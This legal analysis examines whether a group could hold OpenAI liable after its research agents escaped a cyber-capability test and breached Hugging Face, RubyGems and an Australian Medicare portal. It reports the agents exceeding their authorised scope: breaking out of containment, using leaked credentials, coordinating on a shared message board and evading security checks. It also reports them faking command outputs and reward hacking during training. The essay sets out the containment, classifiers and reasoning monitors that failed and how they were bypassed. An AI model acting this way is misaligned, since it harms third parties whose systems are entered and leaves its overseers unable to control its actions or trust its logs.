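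In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure access and to know that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind, so a hacker who releases a program to attack whatever it finds can still commit the offence. But a developer who meant to keep a program inside a sandbox is in a different position, and Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap. It is less clear that the Act covers someone who carelessly or recklessly releases a system that goes on to hack others. Another section covers recklessly impairing a computer, but only if the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised.

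Mishcon de Reya also points out that the next organisation in this position will find it harder to say it could not have foreseen what happened. The same is true of OpenAI, because whatever its staff knew on 7 July, they now know that agents in a supposedly closed test can spend days inside another company's systems. If OpenAI ran a similar test with similar safeguards and its agents broke out again, LASST would find it much easier to prove knowledge or willful blindness.

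## The missing safeguards and the warning signs before the breach

LASST accuses OpenAI of intentionally weakening its guardrails and of continuing its tests after its agents were out of control. OpenAI has conceded that it deliberately switched off its production classifiers for the tests, and it accepted in August that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It has not conceded that any of its staff knew the agents would attack another company. LASST infers that knowledge from what OpenAI has admitted.

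OpenAI's decision to switch off the classifiers does little to support that inference, because it had a legitimate reason for doing so. The events from May to 7 July are better evidence, because they could show that staff knew agents were already escaping but continued the tests.

### Why the classifiers were off

In OpenAI's public products, the classifiers stop dangerous hacking tasks from reaching the model. ExploitGym consists of such tasks, so the classifiers would have blocked much of the test. A laboratory also needs to know what its model can do without classifiers, because someone might bypass them or steal the model.

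In the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) confirm that the classifiers were "intentionally off". They thought the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face, though testing this was outside their remit. LASST should have no trouble proving that OpenAI chose to run the agents without the classifiers, but OpenAI could still have expected its other barriers to hold.

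Those other barriers were mostly meant to contain the agents. Each agent ran in its own container, an isolated software environment, and OpenAI controlled the container's network connections separately. Besides using Artifactory, some agents could read web pages through a controlled cache. A security tool monitored for suspicious activity. On 9 July an agent broke out of its container and tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI reports that its network controls blocked the attempt. The agent then got out through Artifactory.

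LASST may have a stronger argument about the safeguards that OpenAI could have kept. The tests also lacked the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's public coding agents to stay within bounds, and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. After the breach, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments with both. With the public product's set-up and instructions, the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by more than 99 per cent. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on. OpenAI could answer that instructions and reviewers might also lower a model's score, and that it learned how well they worked only after the breach.

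That answer does not cover monitoring, because OpenAI could have had a program read the agents' written reasoning during the tests without affecting their scores. It already did this for some of its models' work, but had focused on coding inside the company rather than research tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitor it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

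### What staff knew before the tests resumed

Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint bases its timeline on four dates: internet access by 26 May, administrator control of Artifactory on 26 June, the shutdown on 5 July and the restart on 7 July. LASST took them from OpenAI's technical report, which describes what various teams saw but does not name the employees involved.

#### May

The trouble started before the earliest date in the complaint. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that relied on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed. Four days later another agent, missing a different file, left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply, creating the first message board. As in July, the trouble came from tasks the agents couldn't complete.

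By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access around the same time, more than six weeks before the breach. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom it told.

Agents had also started using other people's Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May one used an exposed user credential to search for a missing file. On 26 May others found six more credentials, used them to create a repository, and set up a small program on Hugging Face's site to relay their web traffic. OpenAI says this activity came from unrelated research and that it has no evidence of a link to the breach Hugging Face disclosed in July.

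Even without a link, these incidents could be the most useful part of the record for LASST, because they involve the same victim and the same kind of access. If the team that noticed the forbidden internet access also saw agents using strangers' accounts, OpenAI knew in May that its agents were entering other people's systems without permission, which is very close to what the anti-hacking law requires. If OpenAI discovered the account use only during its investigation after the breach, the incidents don't show what staff knew on 7 July. OpenAI's report does not make clear when it found out, so LASST would have to establish that in discovery.

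#### From 26 June to 5 July

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym test exploited a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory, and created administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network for open connections. Staff traced the scanning to the test and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a "network pivot", meaning a machine used to reach others. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the test.

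Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. This date probably looks the worst for OpenAI, because the right people had largely correct information and let the agents continue. But it is mixed evidence of willful blindness, because these employees investigated the alert. LASST would have a stronger argument if it could show that they understood "network pivot" to mean a route into other companies' computers, not just into other parts of OpenAI's network.

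There is no sign that OpenAI's staff discovered the administrator takeover that day. OpenAI says it discovered this on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents had knocked out Artifactory late the night before. Staff then found an unauthorised account and other changes that pointed to a full takeover. They took the server offline, kept its storage for investigation and revoked the agents' credentials.

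#### The restart on 7 July

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used, stopped giving new tests the shared password, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Cyber tests resumed the next day. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI approved the restart and its researchers then launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days.

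The people who handled the shutdown therefore knew that agents had found a new flaw on their own and used it to take over a server. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point, or realise how significant the agents' communication was. Staff had already identified the board on 27 June, and OpenAI's report does not explain why the news had not reached those leaders. The leaders' lack of knowledge may not matter much legally, because what the staff knew probably counts as OpenAI's knowledge. But knowing about the board does not mean that OpenAI knew agents would break into Hugging Face.

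The repairs help OpenAI's case, because a company that wanted to avoid the truth would be unlikely to have rebuilt the server and told the manufacturer about the flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server also failed on 6 July, which might have reassured anyone who checked.

Despite the repairs, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR's investigators examined. OpenAI had wiped the old messages from the server, but it had trained the research model while the board and internet access were available, and agents running on that model soon found a new way to leave notes.

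On this record, OpenAI's staff look careless or perhaps reckless on 7 July, which is not enough for the hacking claim.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a July Reuters report in which a source said that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in some earlier tests. The phrase doesn't specify who disconnected them. If agents did, OpenAI had one more warning. If employees did it to avoid alerts, LASST would be much closer to proving its case. Reuters could not establish whether these incidents were connected to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

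### The two reports of 26 August

OpenAI wrote its technical report after an internal investigation that drew on METR's findings about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's outside lawyers were closely involved, and the company describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist them. OpenAI may therefore argue that legal privilege protects much of CrowdStrike's work from disclosure to LASST. LASST could still use the published report, because a court can generally accept a party's own statements as evidence against it.

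METR's report is more independent but covers much less of what LASST has to prove. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They read from about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

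OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, as Forlini (2026) also reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the training incidents in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

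As a result, a judge can learn a good deal about the agents from METR's work, but very little about OpenAI's employees. The public has only OpenAI's own account of who knew what before 7 July.

#### Awareness of wrongdoing

The investigators found that agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators saw no agent conclude that attacking Hugging Face was a legitimate part of the test. Still, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the message board quickly joined the attack. Almost all of a sample of 100 agents said they wanted information about how their work would be scored, or access to the scoring program itself.

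Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked account. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and both respected the veto. Much more often, agents acknowledged a problem and carried on, sometimes reasoning that the task was impossible and their peers were doing it too.

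This finding has some weaknesses. The search for signs that agents knew they were out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, to read much of them. They noticed that it tended to adopt the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This bias would more likely make the agents look better than worse, so it does little to help OpenAI deny that the agents recognised what they were doing.

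#### Why no agent told a person

A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting it was not their job, and others saw no way to do so. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Worried agents sometimes posted their concerns on the message board instead, which alerted only other agents.

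LASST quotes METR's finding in its complaint. The finding is limited as proof of what OpenAI knew, because if no agent reported anything, no employee learned of it that way. It is better evidence about the design of the tests. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents without anyone reading their reasoning in real time, and at least some of the agents saw no obvious way to raise an alarm. The agents often planned how to get past automated security checks, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive humans. A monitor that read their reasoning would therefore probably have found the problem quickly, and OpenAI now says its own monitor would have done so.

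The investigators also found that agents had faked the recorded results of some of their own commands. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained such fakes, all apparently small tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different runs, and METR found no faked record that changed the overall account of events. Still, both sides in the lawsuit will rely on these logs, and either could use the finding to question transcripts that hurt its case.

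### Whether the models had reached the "critical" level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, promises certain safeguards when a model reaches a "high" or "critical" level in areas such as cybersecurity. Platformer explains that a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI has said that if it develops such a model, it will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard.

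Some AI safety experts said in July that the breach showed OpenAI had reached this level. The agents had found and exploited unknown flaws without human help and taken over servers at a real company. OpenAI later supported that view by writing in its technical report that agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

The definition leaves OpenAI room to disagree. It refers to *many* hardened and critical systems, but the agents broke into only a small number, and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical. The agents first got into Hugging Face using leaked passwords, so the breach did not rely solely on finding new flaws. It is also unclear whether a definition written for a model covers what hundreds of agents achieved together over several days.

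OpenAI did not answer when Platformer asked whether the model qualified. It told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. In that report, OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses models under the framework, but it does not give a level for the research model. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and models derived from it. It presented this as part of its response to the breach and continued developing other models.

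The framework is a company policy, not a law, so breaking it would not by itself violate the UCL's unlawful prong. It could still be evidence of what OpenAI knew. A "critical" rating before 7 July would show that OpenAI thought the model could break into well-defended systems, but nothing public suggests that it had given that rating. The experts' argument depends on the breach itself, so it cannot show what OpenAI knew beforehand. The flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July is better evidence for LASST. By then, OpenAI's staff knew that agents could find and exploit a new weakness unaided, even if they had seen this happen only once.

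### OpenAI's account of its mistakes

The California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. The difference matters to LASST because signs that OpenAI merely missed would not support the hacking claim. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. LASST will want to know how many of those incidents came before 7 July and who heard about them.

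OpenAI describes its errors mostly as weaknesses in its systems and procedures. It says it needed overlapping barriers that did not all depend on one another, wider monitoring, and clearer rules about who makes decisions when agents misbehave. OpenAI calls the breach as much a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, as of security. In a later review, it found that the research model's training had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the breach. In one exercise, an agent exploited a weakness to copy the program it was meant to recreate, and received a good score. Attempts to probe off-limits systems became more frequent during at least one of the training runs that produced the model.

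The corrections began on 20 July, when OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and cut its research agents off from Artifactory. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines, which separate them more strongly from the underlying computer, with two independent layers of network restrictions. OpenAI now also monitors the written reasoning of its most advanced models during training and tests. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, they would have been expected to pause the test after the alert of 27 June, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

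Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code would limit any attempt by LASST to present these changes as proof that OpenAI could have done better in July. It bars evidence of later precautions when a party offers it to prove negligence or other culpable conduct, so that companies are not punished for making repairs. OpenAI could invoke it to keep much of its action plan out of the argument about fault, but probably not its description of what happened in May and June.

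OpenAI still says it runs its cyber-capability tests, on both public and internal models, without classifiers that block dangerous activity. It plans to build a stronger sandbox around the tests and monitor the agents more closely.

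## The claim that the testing itself was unfair

In its second claim, under the UCL's unfair prong, LASST accuses OpenAI of testing its models in a way that leaves outsiders to bear the harm when something goes wrong. This claim does not require a judge to decide what anyone at OpenAI knew or who "accessed" Hugging Face. A judge who thought that OpenAI's staff were careless on 7 July but did not know their agents would enter another company's computers would reject the hacking claim but could still accept this one.

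The unsettled meaning of "unfair" is a drawback for LASST. The UCL does not define the word, California's appeals courts have used three different tests for it, and the state's Supreme Court has not chosen among them.

OpenAI could first argue that the unfairness claim must fail if the hacking claim does. Federal judges in California often reject an unfairness claim that rests on exactly the same conduct as a failed claim under another prong, as one of them noted in *Hadley v. Kellogg* (2017). But an unfairness claim can sometimes succeed when another claim fails. In Epic's suit against Apple, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction against Apple's rule barring app developers from telling iPhone users about cheaper ways to pay. According to a summary by the law firm Severson, Epic proved that the rule was unfair even though it failed to prove its antitrust claim.

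An unfairness claim against OpenAI has outlasted an unlawfulness claim before. Akin Gump's *More Allegations Against OpenAI Dismissed* (2024) reports that in February 2024 a federal judge dismissed authors' claims that OpenAI had competed unlawfully or fraudulently by training on their books, but let their claim that it had competed unfairly proceed. She dismissed that claim too in July because federal copyright law displaced it, but that ground has no obvious counterpart in LASST's case. LASST's safest course is to base its unfairness claim on how OpenAI ran its tests, not just on the intrusion, so that the claim stays distinct from its unlawfulness claim.

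### Who pays when a test goes wrong

Lotz quotes the complaint as accusing OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making". Economists call a cost external when it falls on someone other than whoever caused it, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. OpenAI stood to learn about its models from the July tests. Hugging Face had no say in the tests and did not know about them, but it had to pay for the clean-up.

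This might lead a company to take too little care. Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitoring system costs $1 million, and that running the tests without it creates a 10 per cent chance of an intrusion that costs outsiders $20 million. The expected harm is $2 million, so the monitoring is worth buying. But a company that would not have to pay for the intrusion saves $1 million by going without the monitoring.

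OpenAI had losses of its own in July, when its agents knocked out one of its servers and it gave up its research model. Those losses and the need to protect its reputation give it a reason to be careful, though not necessarily as careful as it would be if it also had to pay Hugging Face's bills.

LASST connects this accusation to an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations released on 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its technical report on the breach. Welch (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Collective Action on Cyber Defense*, reported the signatories' warning that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months. The signatories urged every organisation to fix its worst weaknesses and raise its standards for the software it buys and builds. The complaint quotes their call to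 "[m]ake cyber defense an immediate leadership priority". LASST seems to be arguing that OpenAI told other organisations to spend money on defence only weeks after the breach by its own agents had shown why they might need it.

The letter is weak evidence that the testing was unfair, though it makes a good debating point. The signatories, who included Hugging Face, were mostly worried about criminals and hostile states using AI, not about laboratory accidents. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they wanted leading AI companies, not just potential victims, to do some of the work by offering defenders their most capable models during major incidents, along with money and training. It adds that no signatory committed to a deadline or a sum.

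Organisations would have to pay for much of this security anyway. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence* that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act made much of what the signatories wanted mandatory from 11 September. LASST could therefore blame OpenAI for at most a small part of the rising cost of defence.

OpenAI's later policy post, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (21 October), is more useful to LASST. It says that AI creates new risks "when AI systems act beyond their intended boundaries". That phrase describes the July breach much better than a warning about criminals does.

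### Three tests and no settled choice

The confusion dates from *Cel-Tech*, a 1999 decision in a dispute between companies selling mobile phones. The California Supreme Court thought the older definitions of "unfair" were too vague to guide businesses, so it held that a company suing a competitor must tie the unfairness to the policy of the antitrust laws or show a threat to competition. A footnote, quoted in Daily Journal's *Unfairness in consumer protection cases*, limited this test to suits between competitors and did not address consumer cases.

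Appeal courts then disagreed about which test to apply in consumer cases. They split among three, usually called the balancing test, the tethering test and the Section 5 test, as described in The UCL Practitioner's blog post *Three-way split on "unfair" conduct* (2020). In *Capito v. San Jose Healthcare System* (2024), the California Supreme Court acknowledged that the standard for consumers was "currently unsettled" but did not settle it. The California Attorney General had asked the court to adopt the balancing test in the *Capito AG Amicus Brief* (2024).

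LASST is not OpenAI's competitor and is not suing as its customer, so none of these tests was designed for a plaintiff like it. When published appeal decisions conflict, a California trial judge may choose which to follow. The San Francisco judge will most likely use a test from the consumer cases, and the choice of test could decide the claim.

#### Weighing the harm against the usefulness

Under the balancing test, a judge weighs a practice's harm to its victims against its usefulness to the defendant and the public. Judges often add an older formula, under which a practice is unfair if it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". The Court of Appeal used this approach in 2018 in *Candelore v. Tinder*, a case about the dating app charging people aged 30 and over more for its premium service. Neither side disputed the choice of test, so the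 case did little to settle the law, as The UCL Practitioner's *New opinion addresses UCL "unlawful" and "unfair" prongs* (2018) notes.

This is probably the best legal test for LASST. The breach harmed Hugging Face, though it barely affected the company's customers. LASST will want the judge to consider the risk as well as the actual damage, because agents with that much access could have done far more harm.

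OpenAI has a strong argument that the testing was useful, because a company that releases a model without knowing how well it can hack puts everyone's security at risk. If the judge weighs the July breach against the value of testing dangerous models at all, OpenAI should win.

Instead of attacking all such testing, LASST can ask what OpenAI gained by testing *without particular safeguards*. The best example is monitoring of the agents' reasoning, which would not have affected their scores and, by OpenAI's estimate, would have alerted the company in time. The comparison is then between the harm to outsiders and the money and time OpenAI saved by not extending its monitoring to these tests. OpenAI can object that this is hindsight, but on 7 July it already had a fairly clear reason to watch the agents more closely, because it had just rebuilt a server they had taken over.

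OpenAI's later conduct supports LASST on this point, because the company has added monitoring without giving up the tests. OpenAI might try to exclude that evidence under section 1151 of the Evidence Code, which limits the use of later precautions as evidence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the section does not cover strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. LASST could argue that an unfairness claim doesn't require that proof either, and that it is offering the evidence only to show that a safer test was possible.

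The balancing test also helps LASST procedurally. Weighing harm against usefulness requires evidence from both sides, so California courts have said they usually can't do it on a demurrer, a request to dismiss a claim before either side presents evidence. *McKell v. Washington Mutual* (2006), about fees charged to mortgage borrowers, is one example. If the claim survived a demurrer, LASST would get discovery and could learn what the missing safeguards would have cost.

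#### A policy the legislature has declared

Some courts think the balancing test leaves too much to a judge's personal sense of fairness. In *Gregory v. Albertson's* (2002), the plaintiff sued a supermarket chain for keeping the lease on a closed store and leaving it empty, alleging that this was meant to shut out competitors and harmed the neighbourhood. The Court of Appeal rejected the suit, holding that a claim based on public policy must be "tethered" to a specific provision of a constitution, statute or regulation, and that harm to the neighbourhood was not enough.

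A general complaint about externalised harm would probably fail this test for the same reason. LASST needs to rely on a statute, and the obvious one is the anti-hacking law, whose purpose, stated in its opening declaration, is to widen protection against unauthorised access. LASST could also cite AB 316 as evidence that the legislature wants developers to be held responsible for what their AI does.

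OpenAI would reply that the legislature banned only *knowing* access, and that LASST is using the unfair prong to avoid a requirement it can't meet. The objection is serious, and LASST's best response comes from *Cel-Tech*, which treats conduct as unfair if it violates the policy or spirit of an antitrust law because its effects are comparable to a violation. LASST could argue by analogy that the effects here were comparable to those of a knowing breach, since Hugging Face had to do the same repairs whether or not anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents would do. The argument is reasonable, but a cautious judge may feel that accepting it would rewrite the statute.

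#### The test from federal trade law

The third approach comes from section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair practices. The California Court of Appeal adopted it for consumer cases in *Camacho v. Auto. Club of So. California* (2006). The judges thought tethering did "not comport with the broad scope" of the UCL, according to The UCL Practitioner's *New UCL "unfair" prong decision* (2006). Under their test, a plaintiff must show that consumers suffered a substantial injury, that they could not reasonably have avoided it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

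Camacho, an uninsured driver, rear-ended an insured one and objected to how a collection company pursued him for $9,377.51. He lost, partly because he could have avoided the problem by buying insurance. The borrower in *Davis v. Ford Motor Credit Co. LLC* (2009) lost an unfairness claim over late fees, which he could have avoided by paying on time.

Hugging Face, by contrast, could not opt out of a test it had never heard of. OpenAI might argue that better security would have kept the agents out, pointing to the weaknesses they exploited and the passwords that users had left in a public dataset. That may be true, but the argument comes close to what LASST complained about in the open letter, that OpenAI expects outsiders to protect themselves from its mistakes. A judge would be unlikely to find that Hugging Face could "reasonably" have avoided the breach just because its security had weaknesses.

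LASST would have more trouble showing a substantial injury to *consumers*. Hugging Face is a business, and its users lost very little. The federal regulator has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, and it counts a small harm to many people as substantial, but LASST would still be stretching a test about customers to cover a third party.

The closest federal precedent is *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015). Hackers had broken into the hotel group's computers three times and obtained payment details of more than 619,000 guests. Wyndham argued that the criminals had caused the harm, but a federal appeals court held that a company's poor security can be unfair even if someone else carries out the attack. OpenAI's position is worse in one way, since it built and launched the agents that carried out the attack. But Wyndham's guests had trusted the company with their data, and Hugging Face had no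 comparable relationship with OpenAI's research tests.

The final step, weighing the benefits, would go much as it does under the balancing test.

### Whether judges should set the rules for testing AI

OpenAI's broadest objection would be that this claim requires a single judge to set policy for an industry. Experts disagree about how much risk the public should accept in return for better knowledge of AI models, and a judge hears only from the two sides in one case. A ruling against OpenAI could also lead other laboratories to test less, or to test in places where California's courts can't reach them.

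California courts sometimes refuse UCL cases for this reason. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a hospital operator complained that an insurer had shifted financial risk onto a doctors' group, which went bankrupt and left the hospital unpaid. The Court of Appeal declined to decide how insurers should share such risks, because that would have drawn it deep into the economics of health care. LASST also complains that a company shifts its risks onto others, so OpenAI would have good reason to cite the case.

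*Capito* may be even more useful to OpenAI. A patient sued over an emergency-room fee that the hospital had not warned her about. The Supreme Court held that the UCL did not require hospitals to give more warning than health regulations did, because an extra duty would upset the balance lawmakers had struck between clear prices and prompt care. OpenAI could argue that California has struck a balance for AI too. SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. A year earlier, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have gone further by requiring developers to take reasonable care against such risks.

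SB 53 is less comprehensive than the hospital rules were. LASST itself describes it as a transparency law, like New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and the July breach did nothing close to that. It creates no agency to inspect or approve tests, so a judge who decided this case would not be doing a regulator's job. A law that clearly permitted a practice would protect OpenAI under *Cel-Tech*, but SB 53 does not clearly permit a practice just by failing to mention it.

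LASST can also argue that the legislature has already left it to judges to decide whether new practices are unfair, and that lawmakers can change the law if they disagree with a ruling. The legislature wrote the UCL in general terms to cover what the state, in a brief in the Apple case, called "a broad range of wrongful business conduct" (State of California (2022)). The California Supreme Court took a similar view in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration, Inc. v. Superior Court*, when it left the UCL's broad standard of fairness to judges rather than juries. In *California's Unfair Competition Law*, which is about competition, Blizzard, Wang and Adelson (2022) made the practical case for using this flexibility against powerful technology platforms while legislatures were still debating new rules. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, where new laws arrive no sooner than the problems they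 address.

The objection is strongest if LASST asks the judge to say how AI companies should test their models. It is much weaker if LASST asks only whether OpenAI acted unfairly by restarting these tests two days after discovering that its agents had taken over a server, and without a system to read what the agents were planning. A judge could decide that question without setting safety rules for the industry.

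## The intrusions at RubyGems, in Australia and elsewhere

LASST's complaint also lists hacks that came to light after July, including one at the software registry RubyGems and others on Australian government websites, as Constantin reported. OpenAI can partly explain the July breach of Hugging Face by an unusual test in which it had told agents to attack software. That doesn't explain the other hacks, in which the agents were doing ordinary research and seem to have turned to hacking when they couldn't get the information they were looking for.

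### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers who use the Ruby language share packages of code. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) found that AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it on 11 May 2026. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) puts the total for May at more than 2,000. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced "a major malicious attack" on 12 May, and the registry closed to new users for about four days.

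The agents also ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, which publishes documentation for Ruby packages. They tried to steal RubyGems users' API keys, the secret codes that let software act on a user's behalf. Someone with a stolen key might be able to publish a tampered package under its real author's name. Kitts and his co-authors don't know whether the agents got any keys. RubyGems independently found and fixed the weakness more than two months later.

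The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026) noted that many packages had "oai" in their names or author details. He was more persuaded by the files the agents fetched, which resembled those sought by other agents that had used abandoned wikis in May and June. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Kitts and his co-authors had access only to the public packages, so they could not read the agents' reasoning.

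OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign, according to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). It was still looking into the report on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). The tasks may well have been harmless, since many of the packages collected public data from British government websites, but that does not answer a complaint about how the agents carried them out.

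RubyGems knew about the attack at once but did not learn from OpenAI who was behind it. The outside researchers published their findings four months later. Willison thought OpenAI may have been silent because it still could not find the attack in its own logs, or because it had found it and decided not to tell RubyGems.

The first explanation would support LASST's claim that OpenAI monitored its agents too poorly to test them fairly. The second could support the hacking claim, but only if staff knew before the tests resumed on 7 July.

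### The Australian health portal

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's universal healthcare scheme, and runs a website of Medicare statistics. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into this site early on 19 June, Australian time, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, which was still the date in the United States.

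The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data, or kept its access. *OpenAI's AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets* (Hensley, 2026) reported that Australian authorities have not found evidence of compromised patient records either. In its November suit, California accuses OpenAI's agents of attacking "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information", which makes the breach sound worse than what has been found so far.

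#### How Australia found out

OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it internally by 12 August. OpenAI published its technical report on Hugging Face two weeks later but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the security team had documented it.

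The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator nine days after the email arrived. Australian agencies were slow to pass it on, but OpenAI caused most of the delay.

Albanese made the breach public on 23 September while in New York for the UN General Assembly. He said he was extremely concerned and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

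#### The apology and the official response

OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it wrote that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and that it should have responded better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI also announced its own Australian task force to help prevent future attacks.

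The apology concedes that OpenAI's models entered someone else's systems without authorisation, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew at the time.

Albanese was warmer towards OpenAI after the apology and praised it for being constructive and open since the breach became public. In early October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee on AI and described new internal safety measures, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

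The Australian government set up its own taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies, and began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency. It also raised the possibility of law enforcement action. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) adds that AI laws planned from 2027 may require companies to report breaches by their own systems. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. None of these steps is a legal finding against OpenAI, and a finding under Australian law would not bind the San Francisco judge.

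### The attempts reported from 23 September

On the day Albanese spoke, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published evidence of three more attempted hacks. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, using public records from a web security service. They found no sign that any attempt had succeeded and called the activity minor, but their data was incomplete, so they could not rule out a successful hack elsewhere.

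The New York Times reported the same three attempts that day, along with the Medicare breach. According to Hensley, OpenAI confirmed all four to the newspaper. The confirmation matters most for the University of New Mexico attempt, because Transluce could directly link only the other two attempts to agents OpenAI had already acknowledged.

A week later, the day after LASST filed its complaint, Transluce reported two more attempts in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026).

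| Target | Date | Outcome | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | No sign of success | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Data USA, a free source of US public data | 28 May | No sign of success | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Officials say no private information was obtained | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| US Department of Education civil rights data | 17 June | Failed; department found no effect on services | Unconfirmed |
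| Library and Archives Canada | May or June | Failed; officials found no compromise | Unconfirmed |

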